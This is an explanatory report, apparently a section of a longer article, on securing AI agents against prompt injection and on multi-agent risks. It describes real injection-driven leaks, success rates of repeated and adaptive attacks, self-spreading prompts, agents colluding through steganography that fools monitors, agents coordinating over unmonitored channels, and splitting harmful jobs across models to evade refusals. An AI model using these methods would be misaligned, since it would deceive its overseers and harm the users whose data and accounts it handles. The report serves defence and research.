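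GCVE (2025), a public database of vulnerabilities, attributes the flaw to an overly broad list of safe commands. Anthropic fixed the flaw, and users with automatic updates received the fix. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the severity as high (7.1 out of 10).

In both cases, the developer had built a safeguard against this kind of leak but left a gap in it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* finds that all eleven attacks it analyses, including these two, involved a failure to control where information flowed. The Claude Code flaw also shows that a command's usual purpose is a poor guide to what an attacker can do with it.

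### How often do attacks succeed?

An attack success rate means little unless you know how the attackers worked. They may replay a fixed set of old attacks or adjust each attempt after the last one fails, and they may get one try or hundreds.

Early benchmarks gave researchers a common way to test agents. AgentDojo, released in 2024, exposes agents to injected text while they carry out ordinary tasks (97 of them, according to VentureBeat). In 2025, Andy Zou and colleagues reported on a large public competition in which people tried to make AI agents break their rules. The security firm Gray Swan turned successful attacks into a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming. On a Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.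 The success rate against some competing models reached 92%.

Claude models later did so well on Agent Red Teaming that the benchmark could no longer distinguish between them, and Anthropic retired it. The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark for indirect injection. Participants in a public competition wrote attacks for 28 scenarios involving private data, destructive actions, system compromise and payments. Gray Swan kept 1,130 attacks that worked across several models and replayed them without adapting them to the model under test. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

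By September Gray Swan had expanded the set to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Opus 5's rate rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, although the model had not changed. Fable 5.1 did best, at 1.0%, and the best model from another company had a rate of 9.2%. The comparison between companies is imperfect because Gray Swan tested other developers' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. Still, most of those models had rates between 24% and 53%, a gap too large to attribute to the test set-up alone.

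Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. A customer who saw only the coding result would greatly underestimate the risk in a browser.

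Attackers succeed far more often when they can practise. For its coding tests, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that makes 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan trained it on those same scenarios against older models. In July, it succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5, and at least once in 13 of the scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks. This version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 without the safeguards meant to detect injections, and at least once in all 40 scenarios.

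Fable 5.1 did better against the stronger attacker, which succeeded in 56.87% of attempts, always through an older model. A separate safety classifier, which watches for dangerous cyber requests, had redirected about 64% of the requests to that model, Claude Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This is encouraging, but the classifier may have removed the most aggressive attacks before they reached Fable 5.1. The overall rate matters more to users, because a successful attack can harm them whichever model let it through.

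Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target has set up an agent, and repeated attempts may get them caught. This objection seems fair for a company's private system, but it is less reassuring for a mass-market product, because an attacker can install a copy and practise on it in private.

The most optimistic result comes from browser use. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls this a big deal because OpenAI had conceded the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. But 1,290 failed attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.2% per attempt, even if every attempt was independent. The test also provides little evidence about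 attacks unlike those it included.

Newer models continue to improve. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt can still be high enough for an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

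1 − (1 − p)^n

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attacker would need 69 attempts for an even chance of success. Cutting p to 0.1% raises the number of attempts needed to 693, which may be a serious obstacle if someone is watching but a minor one if each attempt is an automatically generated email.

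The measured rates are lower than this formula predicts. The table applies the formula to the single-attempt rates reported above and to others from the same tests.

| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts, measured | Several attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan attacks | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
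| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect injection, July | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, indirect injection, July | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The likely explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that half of them are impossible to break and that 2% of attempts succeed against the other half. The average is still 1%. After 100 attempts, the attacker has broken about 87% of the weak half and none of the strong half, or 43% overall instead of 63%. Any such variation makes the result lower than the formula gives, because extra attempts are wasted on scenarios that the attacker has already broken or will never break.

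Opus 5's July coding result fits this explanation. If every attempt had the same 0.56% chance of success in every scenario, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but Shade broke only 13. Someone whose set-up resembles one of those 13 faces a much higher risk than the average rate suggests.

Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who studies failed attempts can raise p, which the formula treats as constant. Detection limits n. For example, if a company blocks a sender after three suspicious messages, the chance of success within 100 attempts is irrelevant for that sender.

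Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims. If someone sends one hostile email to each of 100,000 people whose agents read their mail, and each email has a 0.1% chance of success, the expected number of hijacked agents is 100. That average holds even if the attempts aren't independent, but if all the agents run the same model, the attempts may tend to succeed or fail together. Each victim receives only one message, so no inbox shows a pattern of repeated attacks.

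## How can an agent be protected from hijacking?

Developers can train the model to resist malicious text, or they can limit what the surrounding software lets any model do. Most products do both. Training lowers an attacker's chance of success but rarely brings it to zero, so an attacker who can keep trying may still succeed. Software limits block the actions they forbid every time, but developers may not think to forbid every harmful action, and the limits may also block work that the user wants done.

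### Making the model resist

In adversarial training, developers write or generate attacks, insert them into practice tasks and reward the model for carrying on with the user's request. Many also train the model on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks whose instructions to follow when they conflict. The developer's instructions usually rank above the user's, and the user's above any in a web page or email. If the invoice agent opens an email containing an instruction to forward the inbox, a model that has learned the hierarchy should treat the instruction as part of the email's content and not follow it.

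Some defences need fewer resources because they change only the prompt, not the model. Spotlighting marks the text so that the model can more easily tell outside material from its instructions. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material.

A classifier is a separate model, often a much smaller one, that scores text for signs of an attack. Developers can use it to check incoming emails and web pages before the main model reads them, or to check the main model's output. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some classifiers examine the main model's internal activity instead. A stricter classifier catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless emails.

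Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, including examples of all these methods except the instruction hierarchy. Some of the defences aimed to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but had tested against fixed sets of old attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. Their software proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to choose the next attempt. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants.

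All 12 defences failed, most of them against over 90% of attacks. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but let through more than 95% of adaptive ones. Meta SecAlign, which relies on training against injections, went from letting through 2% to 96%. Attacks got past three of the four classifiers more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of scenarios, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

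Nasr and colleagues tested defences under conditions that favoured the attacker, who was assumed to have plenty of computing power and could see how confident each classifier was. They examined whether a defence could be broken, not what resources a criminal would need to break it, and their results don't show how often attacks succeed in everyday use. But the results are a good reason to distrust a near-zero attack success rate measured on a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers worth having, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

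Models have improved since then. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. About 3% succeeded, even though the attackers could see the whole conversation, and the rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its general capability, so a customer can't assume that a more capable model is harder to hijack.

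Safeguards around the model account for part of the progress. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that the hijacking rate for Claude Opus 4.8 fell to 0.5% once the safeguards were on. They helped less when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen. According to VentureBeat, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 57.1% of the time with safeguards and 78.6% without them.

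### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, from May 2026, assumes that the model may request anything and examines how to keep the system secure regardless. Operating systems take the same approach to programs, checking whether a program has permission to open a file without trying to judge whether it is well behaved. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, a forerunner of the paper, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) compare a model that is always harmless to software that is always harmless. Security engineers have learned from decades of experience not to count on either.

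The argument rests partly on the history of image-recognition models. Researchers spent years trying to make these models resist manipulated pictures, but attackers kept finding ways to fool them. Language models have so far followed the same pattern. They also have two weaknesses of their own as a security boundary: ordinary language is often ambiguous about what the user has authorised, so even a well-trained model can misjudge a request, and a small change in the input can change what the model does.

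The paper goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past model-based defences. Past failures can't prove this, and recent improvements give some reason to doubt it. The practical advice holds either way, because a robust model makes fewer harmful requests and a check outside the model can stop some of the rest.

A reference monitor is a trusted component that compares every requested action with a security policy before the action runs. An authorised person sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads may loosen it. The monitor, the policy, the sandbox and the operating system form the trusted computing base, the set of parts that must work correctly for the protection to hold. The model is not part of this base. Engineers try to keep the base small because a flaw in any part of it can defeat the protection.

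Least privilege and sandboxing limit what the agent can reach, but they don't prevent misuse of the access it still has. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, a hijacked agent can still send out sensitive data in a message that looks normal.

The principle of complete mediation requires every action to pass through the monitor. If the design firm's owner forbids her agent to send anything, the ban has to cover the mail tool, web forms in the browser and commands in the shell. This is hard because each checkpoint covers only part of the agent's activity. The operating system can detect that a program is contacting a server, but not whether the message is a payment reminder or a stolen contract. The mail tool has access to the message but not to the browser.

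Another language model could serve as the monitor and understand the message, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that an attacker might fool that model too, and that nobody can prove it will apply the policy consistently. Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, describes a compromise in which fixed rules settle most requests, and classifiers and a language model handle the cases that need judgement. This validator runs in a separate process that the agent can't alter. Fokou tested it by assuming that the agent was already hijacked and sending harmful requests straight to the validator. It blocked 98.9% of 280 test cases without blocking any harmless ones. The result is promising, but the system's own designer ran the test on fixed cases, and Nasr and colleagues found this kind of test misleading.

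The trusted parts and the agent's long-term memory, which an attacker may try to poison, also need protection from tampering. *AGENTWARD* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for the OpenClaw assistant that checks notes before they enter long-term memory and can limit a suspicious note to the current session.

### Following the data

Access control determines whether an agent may open a file. Information flow control also limits what can happen to the contents afterwards. The system labels each piece of data, keeps the labels attached as the data moves, and checks them before letting any data out.

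A simple scheme labels data as "untrusted", "secret" or both. A customer's email is untrusted, the firm's bank balance is secret, and a note that draws on both carries both labels. The owner could then prohibit sending secret data to an outside address and using untrusted data to choose the recipient of a payment.

Language models make it hard to keep the labels precise. When a model reads ten documents and writes one sentence, nobody can reliably tell which documents influenced it, so the safe choice is to give the sentence the labels of all ten. After a few steps everything is labeled both untrusted and secret, which researchers call label explosion, and the rules block nearly every action.

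Exceptions keep such a system usable. Declassification releases a particular secret, for example to tell a customer what that customer owes. Endorsement lets the system trust a particular piece of untrusted data for a set purpose, for example after the owner has confirmed a new address. Each exception is also a possible leak, so somebody has to decide who may grant it.

### Eleven attacks and the principles they violated

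*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* tests its principles on eleven attacks that security researchers demonstrated on real products. The table lists its conclusions. "Human weak link" means the design relied too heavily on a person, or an agent acting like one, to avoid being tricked.

| Attack | Outcome | Principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Private data left through a disguised link | Least privilege, complete mediation, information flow |
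| Devin, exposed ports | A coding agent put its files on the public internet | Least privilege, information flow |
| Devin, secret leaks | The agent leaked secrets | Least privilege, information flow |
| ChatGPT memory (SpAIware) | Conversations leaked continuously | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| Amp | A coding agent ran an attacker's commands | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| DeepSeek | The attacker took over a user's account | Complete mediation, information flow |
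| Terminal DiLLMa | A model's output hijacked the user's terminal | Complete mediation, information flow |
| ChatGPT Operator | Injected text hijacked a browsing agent | Information flow, human weak link |
| Cursor (AgentFlayer) | A coding tool leaked passwords and keys | Least privilege, information flow |
| Claude Code | A coding agent leaked a developer's keys | Least privilege, information flow |
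| AI ClickFix | A web page tricked an agent into running a command | Least privilege, information flow, human weak link |

The verdicts involve some judgement. The paper's case descriptions also list least privilege for the ChatGPT attack, and complete mediation and tamper resistance for Cursor. Information flow appears in every row, so it is important but doesn't help much in choosing what to fix first.

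The table also can't show how common each failure is. Ten of the eleven attacks come from Johann Rehberger, a co-author of the paper who writes Embrace The Red, so the sample reflects what one researcher looked for. Each attack broke a principle, but a product that kept to the principle might have been less useful. The paper acknowledges this for AI ClickFix, where requiring the user's consent before an agent copies anything from a web page into a terminal would restrict the agent and leave the user to judge whether the text was safe.

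### One malicious email in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is probably the best-known attempt to build these principles into an agent. It develops Simon Willison's idea of dividing the work between two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

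Suppose the design firm's owner has now allowed her agent to send email. She asks it to send the list of unpaid invoices to the address in her accountant's latest message. But a stranger has written to her under the accountant's name. The email includes the stranger's address and an instruction to forward the whole inbox there.

The privileged model sees the owner's request and the tool descriptions, but not the email. Its plan might look like this in simplified form:

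```
message  = latest_email(sender="accountant")
address  = quarantined_model("Find the address", message)
invoices = unpaid_invoices()
send_email(to=address, text=invoices)
```

The interpreter runs the first line, which fetches the stranger's email, and labels the email with its origin. On the second line, the quarantined model reads the email. The instruction to forward the inbox may well fool this model, but the model can only return a value, and no line of the program forwards the inbox. The model returns the stranger's address, which the interpreter labels as coming from that email. The third line fetches the invoices, and the interpreter labels them as private and attaches a list of who may read them.

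Before running the last line, the interpreter checks the policy. Suppose the policy lets private data go only to people allowed to read it. The stranger isn't one of them, so the interpreter blocks the email.

Separating the models stops the stranger's email from adding a new action, but only the policy stopped the stranger from abusing an action already in the plan. If the accountant really had changed address, the policy would also have blocked an email to the new address, at least until the owner approved that address. Neither protection guarantees that what the quarantined model returns is true. If the owner had asked for a summary of the stranger's message, the stranger could have made that summary false.

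### What CaMeL costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models working in teams of agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. For GPT-4.1, the most vulnerable of the five, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. The few attacks that got past CaMeL did so as information passed from one agent to another. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the attacks were not adaptive.

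CaMeL also reduced the agents' completion rate on a set of industrial maintenance tasks, by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. These tests separated the models but used no security policies, so the losses come from the separation alone.

Policies can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that switching on the policy checks halved CaMeL's completion rate on a set of banking tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The comparison used an adapted version of CaMeL and came from a competitor, so it may understate what a carefully configured system can do. Even so, the result is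 hard to reconcile with *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which describes CaMeL's task performance as "comparable".

Most failures in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests happened because the privileged model had to commit to a plan before reading the data. When an ordinary invoice agent finds that a customer disputes a bill, it can search for an email about a discount, but under CaMeL it can do so only if the plan already included that search. The privileged model also needs a description of each tool's output format in advance, so somebody has to document the tools first.

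Running two models also uses more tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as without a defence. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a version of the two-model design for agents that operate a computer through its screen used 1.88 times as many tokens.

CaMeL's protection also has gaps. Garby and colleagues found cases where it fails to track where data came from, although the Frontier Model Forum describes its tracking as always exact. Suppose a program changes a value only if the bank balance is high. An unchanged value also reveals something about the balance, but CaMeL labels the value secret only when it changes. Garby and colleagues built an alternative and used a computer proof checker to prove that its tracking rules are sound. The alternative completed about as many banking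 tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

### Never all three at once

A much simpler rule is that no agent should have all three parts of the lethal trifecta, which are private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. A company can apply the rule without labelling data or rewriting the harness. The Frontier Model Forum suggests the rule for higher-risk uses while defences against prompt injection are still maturing.

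The rule excludes many tasks people want agents to do. A customer-service agent reads strangers' messages, looks up their orders and replies, so it has all three. An agent that arranges meetings reads invitations, checks a private calendar and replies. Even legal research can break the rule, because an agent that reads a confidential contract and then searches the web may reveal the contract's contents in its queries.

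An agent can still do some of these tasks if a person takes over one part. For instance, the customer-service agent could draft replies for an employee to send. Some developers also offer a logged-out mode, in which an agent can browse without the user's accounts, though it then can't manage an existing booking. The Forum proposes letting the agent read only messages from trusted senders or part of the inbox, or send messages only to approved recipients. These limits keep the agent more useful, but they reduce the risk without eliminating it, since an attacker may have taken over a trusted sender's account.

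### Asking a person first

Many agents ask their owner for approval before a risky action. This can catch the model's own mistakes as well as attacks, and it suits actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as paying a new supplier. The request has to show what the action will do. If a hijacked model writes the description, the owner might approve "send reminder" without noticing that the bank account has changed.

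Frequent approval requests can make an attack hard to spot. Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times every working day, and one request a year results from a successful attack. The owner would have to spot that request among about 25,000, nearly all of which she should approve. The Frontier Model Forum's worry that users will click through requests without checking them seems reasonable, but the Forum provides no measurements of how often this happens.

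The eleven attacks offer some indirect evidence that approval is fragile. The Cursor attack worked only if the developer had switched off approval for the relevant tool or let the agent run without asking. In the Copilot attack, the data leaked when the user clicked a link that looked harmless. These cases show that people remove or fail such checks, though not how often. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, which covers official guidance from May 2026, notes that agents may also act faster than people can review.

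The software can ask the user for approval less often if it blocks clearly forbidden actions and allows clearly safe ones, leaving the user to judge only the rest. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites recent work that uses data labels this way and plans tasks so that fewer steps need approval.

### Do strict limits make agents useless?

A company could fairly object that nobody will use a defence that lets an agent complete only 29 of 97 tasks. Excessive limits may even make security worse if frustrated users switch them off or move to a less restricted product. Agents are useful because they can adapt to what they find, and CaMeL's fixed plan takes away much of that ability.

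Defenders of strict limits can reply that the limits are becoming less of a hindrance. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' maintenance tests, stronger models lost less performance under CaMeL, perhaps because they are better at anticipating what a plan will need. SecureClaw completed twice as many tasks as CaMeL by letting the model choose each step after seeing the last result, although some attacks on it succeeded and none did against CaMeL.

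Limits can also be stricter where they interfere less with an agent's work. The invoice agent is almost as useful without the ability to send email, because the owner wants to check the reminders anyway. A ban on web access would severely hamper a research agent but barely affect one that sorts scanned receipts. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining firm limits with classifiers, since firm limits alone may not balance security and usefulness well.

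Combining training and classifiers with firm limits seems the most sensible approach for now. Training and classifiers can handle the many decisions that no policy could list in advance, while firm limits cover the few actions that would be disastrous if an attack succeeded. People can also inspect the limits. An administrator can read a rule that allows payments only to existing suppliers, and tightening that rule won't permit anything it previously blocked. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee this. It remains a separate question whether a very capable agent could break out of the limits altogether.

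### The UK's advice on deploying agents

In May 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies from four other countries issued guidance on the careful adoption of AI agents. They recommended using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. DIGIT reports that, in its summary, the NCSC considers an agent not ready for deployment if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain what it does. The NCSC also wants a person to be accountable for the decision to deploy an agent and for the access it receives.

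The second set followed on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had authorised. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes it as interim advice that formal guidance will replace. The advice is for organisations to use sandboxes, human oversight and tightly controlled access. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* adds threat modelling, which means working out in advance how an attack or failure might happen.

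The NCSC also advises organisations to match the controls to the agent's autonomy and to give each agent its own identity, according to *AI agents securing the path from intent to action* (Cunningham, 2026). If an agent uses its owner's account, the logs don't show which of them acted. With a separate account, investigators can trace the agent's actions and an administrator can cut off its access without locking out the owner. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) reports that organisations should also keep the ability to shut an agent down.

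Much of this is beyond a small design firm. According to DIGIT, the August advice is mainly for organisations that build the environments agents run in. The firm's owner can withhold permissions and check drafts before they go out, but she is unlikely to build a sandbox or write a policy for a reference monitor. Her protection depends largely on her supplier's default settings.

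## What new risks arise when agents deal with other agents?

An agent that is reasonably safe on its own can become unsafe when it works with others. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a paper led by Christian Schroeder de Witt of the University of Oxford and revised in April 2026, describes security in such systems as "non-compositional", meaning that checking every agent separately does not show that the group is secure. The paper's broad definition of a multi-agent system includes any two agents that make their own decisions and affect each other, either by exchanging messages or by changing something they share, such as a folder both can edit.

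### How safe agents form an unsafe system

Suppose the owner of the design firm has two agents. Her invoice agent reads private mail and strangers' messages but cannot contact anyone outside the firm. Her ordering agent fills in forms on suppliers' websites but cannot read her mail. Neither has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. She then lets them share a notes folder so that the ordering agent can check which supplier sent which message. A stranger can now send an email that gets the invoice agent to write a note containing private data and an instruction to enter it on a certain website. If the ordering agent complies, the data leaves the firm even though both agents stayed within their permissions.

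Harm can also build up without an attacker. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* includes a small experiment in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. The model could answer about 96% of factual questions about the articles at first, but fewer than 60% by the eighth rewrite. Spread evenly, that is a loss of about 6% per rewrite, which a reviewer comparing one version with the next might not notice. Newer models would probably lose less, but errors could still accumulate when agents summarise each other's work.

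The paper sorts the threats into ten classes:

| Threat | What happens |
|---|---|
| Privacy and information integrity | Agents spread private or false information as they share work |
| Collusion and exfiltration | Agents coordinate or leak data through hidden messages |
| Exploitation | An agent takes advantage of others' computing power, data or trust |
| Swarm attacks | Many agents overwhelm a target or pool scraps of information about it |
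| Heterogeneous attacks | An attacker splits a harmful job among agents with different abilities and safeguards |
| Overseer attacks | Agents deceive or disable the agents that monitor them |
| Cascade attacks | A local compromise spreads through the network |
| Conflict and mixed motives | Agents with competing goals exhaust a shared resource or escalate a dispute |
| Physical attacks | A compromised robot feeds false sensor data to the rest of its fleet |
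| Sociotechnical threats | Groups of agents manipulate people, for example by faking a consensus |

The classes overlap, and the paper deliberately covers threats that are not yet common, so the list does not show how often each one occurs.

### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

In the Morris II study, an early work on self-spreading prompts, researchers built email assistants that stored incoming messages and drew on them when writing new ones. A poisoned message could get an assistant to copy the attacker's text into its next email, along with private data. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the researchers used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees, and in one configuration about one in five generated emails compromised another assistant. Over 20 hops from assistant to assistant, the attack kept working almost every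 time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its success rate fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. These results come from controlled tests. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits a later study, Prompt Infection, with showing that malicious instructions can also pass directly between models.

Morris II relied on software that automatically stored and retrieved the attacker's text. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would adopt an idea and choose to pass it on. They put six agents on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. One agent started with instructions to spread an idea and could only send messages. Another model had rewritten those instructions over several generations to make them spread better. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the dominance of AI over people. An agent counted as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the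 idea at the end.

The AI-dominance idea spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas generally spread more easily, and the whale idea spread even among Haiku agents. Ideas spread much less when the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to pass the idea on. A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". That seems fair, although Nasr and colleagues' results on single agents give reason to doubt that the warning would work as well against an attacker who had practised on agents that received it.

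A model that rarely misbehaves on its own may still continue harmful work that another agent has started. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested four model set-ups on 20 tasks and recorded whether the agents carried out a prohibited action. They did so 0–5% of the time on normal tasks, but 40–95% of the time when they took over a task in which harmful work was already under way. That rate was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when someone asked for the harmful action directly. The researchers inserted the harmful work into the agent's context, which may be more persuasive than an ordinary message from another agent. They did not test whether the agents would pass the harmful work on.

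### When does an infection grow?

If an infected agent messages n others, and each has a probability p of infection, the average number of agents it infects is

R = n × p

If an infected agent messages 20 others, each with a 10% chance of infection, it infects two on average. Those two infect four, and the tenth round adds about 1,000 new infections if enough uninfected agents remain. At 4%, each infected agent infects only 0.8 others on average, so the attack dies out after reaching an average of 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first. With 20 messages per agent, an attack tends to grow only if the chance of infection is above 5%.

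Luck matters in the early rounds. Even at 10%, there is about a 12% chance that the first agent infects no others, and about an 18% chance that the attack eventually dies out. But attackers can start with many agents at once. At 4%, an attacker who hijacks 1,000 agents by email would end up with about 5,000 in total, even though each round infects fewer agents than the last.

A defender can lower either the number of contacts or the chance of infection, p. At a 10% chance of infection, limiting each agent to nine contacts would bring R down to 0.9. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes an experiment in which Peigné and colleagues tried to lower p in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. They gave each agent a false memory of having safely refused a malicious request. The share of runs without a simulated explosion rose from 76.7% to 83.3%, and to 90.0% when the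 agents also remembered warning the other agents. Their willingness to accept unusual but harmless requests stayed at roughly 87% in all three conditions.

### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, let researchers study large numbers of agents interacting outside the laboratory. It gained more than two million registered agents within weeks of its launch in early 2026, according to *Got a Secret?* (2026). *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei et al., 2026) studied 27,269 agents over nine days. Social engineering, which works by persuasion and deceit, accounted for 31.9% of the attacks it found, and prompt injection for 3.7%. Hostile posts attracted six times as much engagement as normal ones. *When Agents Talk* (2026), an analysis of more than 228,000 posts, describes an injection campaign that produced 1,018 posts in one minute, apparently to gain upvotes and followers.

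These figures show that agents encountered hostile text in ordinary use, but an infection also requires agents to obey the text and pass it on. Two-way exchanges were rare in the nine-day study, with only 4.1% reciprocity between agents. It is also unclear how much of the activity came from agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. Wu and colleagues judged in September 2026 that real incidents had still not established the full chain from one agent's deviation to a collective failure.

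### Secret collusion

Agents collude secretly when they coordinate against someone's interests and hide this from whoever monitors them. One method is steganography, hiding a message inside text that looks innocent. For example, two purchasing agents could agree on a price through their choice of synonyms in an exchange about delivery dates.

Motwani and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models could exchange hidden messages while an equally capable model watched. Larger models did this better, and any model did better if the sender and receiver shared knowledge that the monitor lacked. In theory, two agents that share a secret key can produce text that is statistically indistinguishable from ordinary output, so a more careful monitor would not help. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes another method, in which each message is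 true and harmless but the sequence of messages carries the signal.

One defence against codes hidden in agents' messages is to have another model paraphrase every message, which should scramble the codes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports a test of this in ChatDev, a system in which agents with different roles write software together. The agents tried to build five small programs, mostly games, ten times each. They fully succeeded 15 times out of 50 without paraphrasing, four times with simple paraphrasing, and three times with paraphrasing that took account of the context. Some hidden channels still survived. Full success was uncommon even without the defence, so stronger models might cope better with reworded messages, but on these results few companies would accept such a large drop in performance.

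Monitors can also examine the models' internal activity instead of their messages. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) introduced NARCBench, a benchmark for this approach. Detectors separated colluding from honest agents perfectly on the kinds of collusion they were trained on, but did much worse on unfamiliar kinds. A company would mainly need protection against unfamiliar kinds, because it can't know beforehand which scheme its agents will use.

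There is little evidence from outside the laboratory that agents collude through steganography, which means hiding messages in text that somebody else is reading. In December 2025, *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* judged that models still could not collude consistently. The closest real case may be the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI agents coordinated through unmonitored channels rather than hidden messages. However, successful steganography would leave little trace, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

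### Attacks split among agents

An attacker can also divide a harmful job so that no single agent does anything that looks harmful. Jones and colleagues tested this in 2024 by trying to get models to write code with security flaws. They paired Claude 3 Opus, a strong model that refused harmful requests, with Llama 2 70B, a weaker model whose safeguards no longer worked. The strong model did the difficult but innocent-looking parts, and the weak model did the easy but plainly malicious ones. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that each model succeeded less than 3% of the time alone, while together they succeeded 43% of the time.

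Both models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But the method needs only a capable model with safeguards and a less capable one without them. Making the capable model refuse more often would not help much, since it receives requests that an honest programmer might also make.

An attacker can use the same approach to gather information. Suppose three agents contact the design firm's customer-service agent. One asks when the owner is on holiday, another asks who approves payments while she is away, and the third asks which bank the firm uses. Each question is ordinary, but someone who has all three answers can write a convincing request for payment. To notice this, the firm would have to work out that the three agents belonged to the same person.

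*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* gives no real-world example of an attack split between models. Suppliers would struggle to recognise such an attack because they see only the requests to their own models. In its call for research proposals, *Multi-Agent Security*, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks how combinations of AI systems can overcome safeguards on individual ones, and how to prevent this.

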